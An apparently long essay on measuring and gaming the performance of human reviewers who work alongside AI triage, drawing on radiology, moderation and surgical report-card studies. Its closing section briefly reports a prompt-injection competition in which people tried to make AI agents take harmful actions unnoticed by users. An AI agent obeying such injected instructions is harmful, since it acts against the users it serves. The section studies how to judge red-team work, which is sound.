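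In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the tasks it cannot do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises this "irony of automation": operators taken off routine control can become worse at monitoring and less ready to step in, although they remain responsible for rare failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to people who oversee AI agents.

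### When problems become more or less common

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in bags and cancers in mammograms.

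*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more lenient when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

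Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, came closer to ordinary work by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference.

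A later study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), used a similar mix of cases and added AI. Half of its 758 Swedish screening mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two of three participating radiologists read each mammogram, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who originally screened the same women. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts and treat each team as one reader.

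| | Original screening | Study without AI | Study with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |
| d′ | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| c | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

All three columns cover the same mammograms, so a selection effect cannot explain the differences. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became stricter without meaning to. That fits the large fall in c, but prevalence alone should not have lowered d′ so much. The original radiologists were different people, and they had the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms, which the study radiologists lacked.

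The AI's advice shifted the radiologists' judgments back towards its own settings, which the researchers had matched to ordinary screening. With the advice, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

Routing may change prevalence far less than these experiments did. In the American mammograms discussed earlier, the cut-off of 0.20 raised prevalence only from 0.76% to 2.2%. Caruso and colleagues found that larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts in strictness. Evans and colleagues planted cases that raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%, and they considered that rise too small to matter. I therefore expect a modest effect in breast screening, and a larger one in a moderation queue that goes from 5% violations to 50%.

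Results from actual screening programmes are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, found that programmes using AI triage recalled 11% fewer women and detected about as many cancers. Ciurescu and colleagues compared programmes that used AI in various ways and found that changes in recall rates after its introduction ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. These figures cover everyone screened, including women whose examinations the AI rated low-risk, so radiologists could have become stricter on the suspicious cases even where total recalls fell.

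### Feedback can reverse the effect

When problems are rare, people sometimes become stricter rather than more lenient. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, volunteers judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people who got no feedback started calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when volunteers judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Rules on harassment or hate speech also have blurred boundaries, so moderators could become stricter as clear violations disappear from their queue.

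In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested how feedback affected 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looking for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% during each block of images. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more lenient, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's strictness changed significantly.

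Feedback matters because people learn from it how common targets are. Someone who keeps answering "no" and is repeatedly told that this is right will conclude that targets are rare. Radiologists already know that cancer is rare, which may be why the effect appeared in the hospital even though they got no immediate feedback.

Strictness can also carry over from one caseload to the next. People in the blood-cell experiment who did the feedback block first were still lenient at the start of the next block, although half the cells were blasts again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, found the same effect after a block in which problems were rare and people got feedback. A reviewer who moves between queues may therefore apply the old queue's threshold for a while, so a manager should score the first days in the new queue separately.

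It is hard to prevent people from missing rare problems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies in 2007, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. The bursts also raised false alarms. A burst of planted cases could make a reviewer temporarily stricter in the same way, but it may not address every cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

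### When the AI hands over a case

Simulations of routing usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

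The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 saw a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This version also withheld a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect system. The figures below cover only the diagnoses for which the second version would withhold the AI's prediction.

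| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral meant the AI was giving no opinion, yet some may still have read it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

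A supervisor could easily mistake this for a loss of skill. A reviewer who only becomes more lenient misses more problems but also raises fewer false alarms. Here misses rose and unneeded treatments stayed the same, so sensitivity (d′) falls from about 0.75 to 0.43 if we take the reported rates at face value. A reviewer who gets 100 true problems would miss 11 more only because of how the AI hands over the cases.

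The effect may fade with experience. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. These results come from an online survey, where no patient depended on the answer. An earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In that experiment, people saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it.

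### Long runs of similar cases

Deferral can also make a caseload lopsided, because AI tends to be less sure about kinds of cases it has rarely seen and so sends people a larger share of them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

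The researchers then tested how a lopsided caseload affects people. They asked 226 online volunteers to sort 150 galaxy photographs, all deferred by an AI, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some got an even mix and others got 90% of one kind. Nobody was told the mix or given feedback.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the caseload | Smooth galaxies identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
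| 90% | 62% |

People did worst on whichever kind was most common. Their raw accuracy across all images was 65% or 66% with the lopsided sets, compared with 75% with the even mix. This is the opposite of the classic prevalence effect, which would make them miss the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, like students who see "B" come up too often in a multiple-choice test. In the lopsided sets, the longer someone had repeated one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

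The result also resembles the blue-dot result, in which people without feedback applied the rare category more broadly. Either way, reviewers who get no feedback may start to flag harmless posts when most of the queue is harmless, and to pass real violations when most of the queue is violations. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, but did not test whether this helps. Their volunteers were not experts, and the explanation involving long runs comes from an exploratory analysis.

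### Expecting the AI to be right

People who check an AI usually know that it is right most of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how knowing this affects people's judgment. They gave 192 volunteers four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The volunteers first answered alone, then questioned a language model and could change their answers. The model was right on three of each person's four questions.

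Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but the model alone would have scored 75%. The volunteers moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, multiplying the odds they gave it by an average of 2.2, compared with 4.5 when it was right. They therefore had some ability to spot its errors, but not enough to score higher than the model alone. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

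Volunteers who first read the model's arguments for both options did better on questions the model got wrong, though not overall. They knew little about the subjects and used an old model, so the numbers may not carry over to experts. But routing could make overreliance worse. If an AI is right on 95% of all cases but only 60% of those it defers, a reviewer who expects 95% accuracy will trust it far too much on the cases they see.

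### Tiredness and time per case

Since the 1940s, researchers have reported that people miss more as a monitoring task goes on. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-examined six laboratory studies of people reading medical images. In the longer sessions, of 60 to 100 cases, readers found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms as they went on. Sensitivity fell most, by 41 percentage points, in a set of 100 chest CT scans with a fixed scrolling speed. In sessions of 27 mammograms, sensitivity rose by 15 points.

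Results differed in ordinary screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used records of 360 specialists who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The study found no fall in the share of cancers detected across 200 consecutive cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

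These specialists set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which may explain why their results differed from those in the laboratory. Norwegian records also showed that false alarms fell greatly during a session, but the number of cancers found fell slightly too. Neither study shows what happens when AI removes the easy cases, because almost every woman in an ordinary screening session is healthy. A session in which every case needs close attention could be more tiring.

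Routing also changes how long a case should take. In the German screening study described earlier, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations the AI had tagged as normal as on unclassified ones. When the AI takes away the quick cases, a reviewer's average time per case will rise even if they work as fast as before. An hourly quota set for the old mix would then force them to hurry, and any extra mistakes would be partly the manager's responsibility.

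### Loss of practice

Budzyń and colleagues found the six-point fall in doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas mentioned earlier. Their study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and after AI arrived, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics pointed out differences between the two groups of patients and the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per procedure.

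In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
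| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse without AI after using it than before. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but the gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the procedures, because those with high detection rates did most of the procedures in the last phase. The study doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

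In both studies, the AI assisted doctors during procedures they still performed themselves, whereas routing takes whole cases away from reviewers. A reviewer who no longer sees routine posts might forget what ordinary ones look like, or might improve from seeing so many difficult ones. None of these experiments involved content moderators or customer-service staff, so applying the findings to them is guesswork.

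### Separating the person from the conditions

The best way to measure the effect of conditions is to follow the same people while the conditions change, as Pedersen and colleagues did. An organisation can introduce new routing for a randomly chosen half of the team first, and for the other half a few months later. Until then, comparing the two halves separates the effect of the routing from that of other changes, such as a new scam or new rules.

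Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity was 84% before the new routing and is 68% after it. The analyst can divide the fall of 16 percentage points in three steps:

1. Run the new routing model on the old cases, and rescore the reviewer's old decisions on those it would have sent to a person. If that gives 78%, the selection effect accounts for 6 points.
2. Compare colleagues on the same kinds of case. If those who switched fell by an average of 6 points and those still waiting fell by 1, the new routing changed people's judgment by 5 points and something else cost everyone 1.
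3. Subtract these from the total, which leaves 4 points specific to this reviewer.

| Part of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Different cases | 6 |
| Effect of the new routing on how people judge | 5 |
| Other changes affecting the whole team | 1 |
| Specific to this reviewer | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last part is usually the least certain. With 100 true problems checked in each period, chance alone could move one reviewer's sensitivity by 12 points in either direction, so a gap of 4 points is no evidence that this person got worse. The average for ten colleagues is about three times as precise. An organisation can therefore often show that its routing harms decisions long before it can tell whether one reviewer has got worse.

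Even a clear remainder may not reflect a lack of skill, because people react differently to the same conditions. In the Swedish study, one reader withdrew 21% of their flags after seeing the AI's advice and the other withdrew 41%. If a reviewer does badly only when the AI's verdict is visible, hiding it until they have decided may help more than retraining. Returning some people to the old routing for a few weeks is a useful check, since any harm caused by the conditions should then shrink.

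To estimate the effects of a long session, the analyst can add case order to the logistic model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = reviewer + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × position in session + b₃ × new routing

Here p is the chance of catching a true problem, and a second model estimates the chance of a false alarm. The reviewer term is different for each person, while b₂ and b₃ measure the effects of long sessions and the new routing on the team as a whole. The analyst can then predict how each person would do at the same point in a session under the same routing. The 2014 reanalysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used models of this kind. With enough data, b₂ can also vary between reviewers, which would show whether someone tires faster than the rest.

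Case order is misleading if harder cases tend to come at a particular time. In part of the English data, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. If the cases at the start of the batch had looked more suspicious, the second specialist's recall rate would have risen. A platform can copy this design by giving two reviewers the same 100 posts and having one read them in reverse order.

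These effects are large enough to distort comparisons between reviewers. At the English recall rates, a specialist who always read 40 cases between breaks would recall about 4.3% of women, and an equally strict colleague who always read 200 would recall about 3.7%. If a manager sets the session lengths, the difference is due to working conditions. If reviewers choose their own breaks, the difference is partly their own doing, and the analyst should report scores with and without an adjustment for session length.

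Adjusting for time per case would excuse someone who is careless, as explained earlier, but it is useful to compare how that time changes across the team. If everyone speeds up and misses more in the week a new quota starts, the quota is probably the cause. If one person hurries while colleagues with the same quota and similar cases do not, the manager has a reason to talk to that person.

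## How scores are gamed, and by whom

Reviewers, their managers and the people who run the routing system can all game a score by deliberately raising it without improving anyone's oversight. The same patterns often arise innocently, from a tight quota or a better record-keeping system, so a suspicious pattern is a reason to look at the cases but doesn't prove that somebody cheated.

### Surgeons who avoid risky patients

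In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons still had reasons to prefer healthier patients. Surgeons can see dangers that the adjustment leaves out. A weak surgeon does almost as well as a good one on healthy patients, so an easy caseload hides the difference. And a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average.

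The researchers used records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They measured how sick patients were by what hospitals had spent on them the year before. Because surgeons choose who gets a bypass, the researchers used heart attack patients, whom nobody selects, as a check.

| Change in previous year's hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
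|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

In the two states, the patients who had bypasses became a healthier group, while heart attack patients did not. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the chance of returning with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the chance of another heart attack rose by about 0.4 points, on a base of 5.5%. But deaths within a year fell by about one point among patients who had a bypass, so anyone who looked only at the operations would have concluded that care was improving.

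Supporters of report cards point to New York, where the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Leivaditis and colleagues note that strong and weak performers both improved. Dranove and colleagues attribute such falls to patient selection. The selection they measured was modest, so it probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although surgeons may also have selected patients on risks that past spending doesn't capture. Dranove and colleagues also caution that they studied only the first few years and that the long-run benefits could be large.

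In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

English bowel cancer surgeons did not start turning away high-risk patients after England began publishing named surgeons' death rates in 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, followed 111,431 people diagnosed before and after the change. They counted everyone with the disease, including those who had no surgery, so refusals would have shown up. The share who had major surgery was 63.3% before and 63.2% after. The predicted death rate for planned operations stayed at 2.7%, while the actual rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the earlier trend. The study had no comparison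 region and covered less than two years of publication, but it shows that publishing scores doesn't always lead to patient selection.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) argues that report cards affect which patients surgeons select only when the public can see them. Even a private score could affect which cases reviewers take if their jobs depend on it.

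### Reviewers who pass on difficult cases

Reviewers can avoid hard cases by skipping them, handing them back or leaving them until someone else takes over. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study of content moderators in India, who routinely got about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. Tania Chatterjee, who led the study, watched by screen sharing as they chose the items they could assess quickly and left the complex ones. They may only have been trying to meet their quota, but leaving hard items can raise a reviewer's accuracy score even when that isn't the intention.

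Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 posts, and the risk model gives each a 10% chance of error. The reviewer can see that 200 of them are unusually tricky, and errs on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. The table shows what happens if the reviewer hands 150 of the tricky posts to an equally skilled colleague with a similar caseload.

| | Keeps every post | Hands back 150 | Colleague who gets the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
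| Posts decided | 1,000 | 850 | 1,150 |
| Errors made | 100 | 55 | 145 |
| Errors expected | 100 | 85 | 115 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.26 |

The two reviewers make 200 errors between them either way. The evidence of selection is that the colleague errs on 30% of the posts that changed hands, although the model predicted 10%. To find this evidence, the organisation needs the log of skipped and returned cases described earlier, which should also include cases that the reviewer lets expire. The share of cases a reviewer declines should appear next to their score.

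Counting every declined case as an error would stop reviewers from declining cases to protect their scores, but it would also punish a reviewer who honestly says they can't read the language. A milder remedy is to have reviewers give an unofficial answer on a random tenth of the cases they decline, while a colleague's decision takes effect. This takes some of honest reviewers' time and may expose them to disturbing material they had good reason to avoid.

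### When passing on a case is the right decision

Moving probably helped some heart patients. In New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as sick as before, while those at other hospitals were markedly healthier. Dranove and colleagues take this as a sign that report cards matched sick patients with better hospitals. But sicker heart attack patients also became less likely to get angioplasty, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. Some apparently went without treatment instead of moving to a better surgeon.

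A supervisor judging a reviewer's referrals should therefore compare the reviewer's unofficial answers on those cases with the colleague's answers. If the reviewer is right 65% of the time and the colleague 85%, the referrals prevent 20 errors per 100 cases. If both are right 70% of the time, the referrals only move errors from one person's record to another's. The reviewer may still have sincerely expected the colleague to do better, so a few unhelpful referrals are weak evidence of gaming. A sharp rise in referrals just before a performance review is more suspicious.

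Reviewers should get credit for referrals that help. The colleague who receives a referred case also needs protection, because these cases tend to be harder than others with the same routing score. The model can include "arrived by referral" as a difficulty factor for that colleague, since the referral was made before they opened the case.

### Making cases look harder

A reviewer can also improve their ratio by raising the number of errors expected. English hospital data show how much a change in recorded difficulty can matter. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, calculated a national mortality index, built like the hospital ratios discussed earlier, that fell from 112 to 85 over five and a half years. When they left patients' recorded co-existing illnesses out of the model, it fell only from 108 to 89. The recorded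 illnesses therefore account for about 8 of the 27 points.

During that time, the share of patients with a recorded co-existing illness rose from 26% to 35%. Expected deaths rose by 15%, from 3.9 to 4.5 per 100 admissions. Patients may really have become sicker, but Jacques and colleagues think it more likely that hospitals got better at recording illness. They conclude that coding explains part of the improvement but not most of it, because actual deaths fell by 15%, from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100. They don't accuse hospitals of exaggerating, and innocent differences in coding can have the same effect.

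Reviewers could game their scores through any difficulty label they can change. Suppose the team errs on 20% of hard cases and 5% of the rest, and a reviewer makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases, of which 300 are hard. The expected number of errors is 95, so the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1.05. If the reviewer marks another 100 of those cases as hard, the expected number rises to 110 and the ratio drops to 0.91.

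In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) recommend plotting actual and expected deaths separately to see which one changed the ratio. In the example, expected errors rise while actual errors stay flat. The reviewer's error rate on "hard" cases also falls, because that category now includes easy ones.

The plot works only if the model stays the same. Jacques and colleagues fitted one model to the whole period, whereas the official index recalculates its weights every quarter. If a whole team gradually inflates its labels, regular refitting can hide the change in the same way.

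The best countermeasure is to set each case's difficulty rating before assigning it. However, an honest reviewer who discovers a hidden difficulty, such as a coded phrase, gets no credit for it. The organisation can let reviewers request a new rating from someone who doesn't know who asked or what the reviewer decided, but each request takes time.

### Following the checker instead of the evidence

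In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, others rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine which notes to publish. In September 2022 X began raising raters' scores when their ratings matched the algorithm's final result and lowering them when they differed. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

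In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and followed 1,202 people who were active before and after the change. The correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters in the minority camp moved towards the majority, and the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

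This looks like raters guessing the verdict and avoiding notes they might get wrong. But the evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Raters who rely less on their own viewpoint may also have become fairer.

A reviewer may be gaming the score if their agreement with the usual checker rises from, say, 80% to 92% while their accuracy against an independent panel stays at 80%. The organisation can rotate checkers, have checkers decide each case before they see the reviewer's verdict, and keep secret which cases will be checked. Reviewers game the checks in a similar way when they recognise planted cases and take care only when they know someone is scoring.

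Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once a model has accounted for the note and the rater's viewpoint. This weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. It also removes the direct reward for joining the majority, but a rater who always sides with their own camp is predictable too, so predictability can't replace a reference answer.

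When checkers rotate, honest reviewers may get conflicting feedback. They still need to know the standard, so the organisation should publish its rules with worked examples and hide only which cases it will check.

### Flagging everything

If managers count only missed problems, flagging every case earns a perfect score. In the Indian study, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove a problematic post than to make it less visible, because removal took two steps and the milder option took four. These moderators were saving effort, not chasing a score, but a badly chosen target could also push people towards removal.

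Planted cases with nothing wrong in them expose over-flagging, because a reviewer's false-alarm rate rises along with the flag rate. Giving each option the same number of steps removes one reason to over-flag. But a supervisor who looks only for high flag rates will also catch reviewers who are cautious because the organisation told them that misses are very serious. The supervisor should therefore compare reviewers' decisions with the relative weight that the organisation said it gives to misses and false alarms.

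### Managers who choose the cases or the exclusions

A manager who assigns work by hand can make a favourite look good and an unpopular reviewer look bad. Risk adjustment doesn't prevent this if the manager knows which cases are harder than their risk scores indicate. In the data, each reviewer's score worsens when they join a certain queue and improves when they leave it.

Having software assign cases at random removes most of the opportunity to game scores by choosing who gets which case. Managers still need to move work around, so they should log each transfer and someone else should audit a sample. The log can expose private matters, for instance if a reviewer asks to leave a queue of violent videos for health reasons. It needs to record that the reviewer asked for the transfer, but not why.

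Managers can also lower a team's measured error rate by leaving cases out of the count. For example, a team that makes 160 errors in 2,000 decisions has an error rate of 8%. After learning the correct answers, its manager excludes 100 cases because "the policy was unclear". Of those, 60 are errors, so the rate drops to 5.3%.

Hospitals can game their death rates in similar ways. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* lists transferring patients, changing the recorded class of an operation and refusing to operate. It also treats a steep rise in UK deaths recorded under palliative care between 2006 and 2013 as evidence of gaming, though better access to such care could also have contributed. Vallance and colleagues checked whether surgeons in England were reclassifying operations as urgent, which would have kept them out of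 the surgeons' published results. The share of major operations recorded as urgent or emergency barely changed, from 15.5% to 15.6%. Audit staff entered the clinical data and deaths came from national records, so surgeons had little opportunity to manipulate the results.

Some exclusions make a score fairer. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons avoided fewer high-risk patients after some places stopped counting patients whose heart attack had led to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. The organisation should write its exclusions down before the scoring period, apply them to everyone and publish results with and without the excluded cases. Fixed rules can be unfair to honest reviewers when something unexpected happens, such as a fault that blurs a day's images, so an independent person should be able to approve a late exclusion without seeing whose score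 it would help.

### Owners who move the cut-off or the labels

The team that runs the routing system can change everyone's score at once by moving the cut-off. In the mammography data of Bernstein and colleagues, a higher cut-off raised the radiologists' sensitivity, but fewer cancers were found overall. A team that wanted to reassure a regulator about human oversight could publish only the sensitivity.

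The cut-off can also make the AI look better than it is. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 posts, the AI would be 93.0% accurate if it decided every post and approved the 100 uncertain ones. If it leaves those 100 to a reviewer, its accuracy on the rest is 96.7%. Sending them to a person is sensible, because the AI would have been right on only 60 of them, but it would be misleading to present the higher figure as an improvement in the AI.

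Changing difficulty labels has a similar effect. If the owners relabel 100 of the 300 hard cases in the example above as ordinary, the expected errors fall from 95 to 80. A reviewer who makes 100 errors then has a ratio of 1.25 instead of 1.05.

When many reviewers' scores jump on the day of a system update, the update is a more likely cause than the reviewers. To check, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same batch of cases, using the records of cut-offs and model versions described earlier. The analyst should keep scores from different versions separate until they have been adjusted for the change. Frequent updates leave honest reviewers with fewer comparable cases, so they wait longer for a reliable score.

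GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefits, had no written procedure for calculating its published accuracy rate. The Board had lost data, and the auditors could not verify the rate for two of the four years they examined.

A platform can also choose its target after seeing the result. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy but not a target set in advance. The law also doesn't define accuracy. The paper proposes that platforms declare the target beforehand and judge decisions by a frozen version of the policy. For reviewers, that version should be the one in force when they made the decision, so that nobody is marked wrong for failing to anticipate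 a new rule.

### Who keeps the score

The Board of Veterans' Appeals also checked its own accuracy by having a team of its lawyers review a random 5% of decisions, and it reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95%. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the team found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that an independent court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had judged free of error, the court still reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

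Veterans appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the three-quarters figure is not the error rate for all decisions. Comparing how the court and the team judged the same decisions gives stronger evidence, although they used different standards. GAO reports that the team counted only "undebatable" errors, which the Board justified as respect for its judges' discretion. Counting only those errors is defensible when correcting a judge, but it makes a published accuracy rate look better than most readers would expect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They concluded that this was "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

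Outsiders can use successful appeals to partly check a platform's own figures. If a platform removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 because the removals were wrong under the original policy and evidence, at least 4.7% of the removals were mistakes. That contradicts a declared limit of 3%, even if a third of the restorations were themselves errors. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the check works in only one direction. A low number of restorations doesn't show that the removals were right, since many users never appeal. The platform also usually decides the appeals, so it could keep the number low by rejecting them.

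An AI company needs someone outside the AI team to choose the cases for checking, hold the reference answers and keep the record of cut-offs. That person should not report to anyone whose bonus or budget depends on the result, including the reviewers' managers. An outsider will know less about the work and may mistake a sound decision for an error, so reviewers need time to explain their decisions and a way to challenge the score.

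## Judging red-teamers and monitors

A reviewer's error rate is the share of their decisions that were wrong, but red-teamers and monitors have no comparable list of cases to measure against. If a red-teamer finds 12 faults in an AI system, those may be nearly all the faults it has or a small fraction of them. A monitor who stopped two dangerous incidents last year may have missed none or ten. To judge either fairly, an organisation first has to establish, or at least estimate, how many faults or incidents there were to find.

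### Why a count of faults misleads

Some targets are much easier to break than others. In a competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, trying to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Difficulty also varies by task. In a ten-day contest described by Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, about 98% of the 217 active participants completed the first challenge and about 34% completed the last.

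Automated tools now find many of the easy faults first. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red-teamer had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It adds that people may still find kinds of attack the system would not consider. A person who tests a system after developers have fixed the faults found by such a tool will probably find fewer faults than someone who tested it earlier.

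Over eight to ten months, several AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May 2026 curl's developers received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl security team upheld one. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. He also saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools, but a low count from code that others have already cleaned is weak evidence either way. A fair test would run all the tools on the same version of curl, from before those fixes.

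Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, show how much the number of reports now depends on tools. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined (Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*). At another programme, the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by April 2026, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). An AI tester called XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a bounty platform, with 285 reported vulnerabilities (NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). Many reports are invalid, and Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says AI has made the already low ratio of valid to invalid reports much worse. An organisation should therefore count only confirmed faults and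 record which tools each person used.

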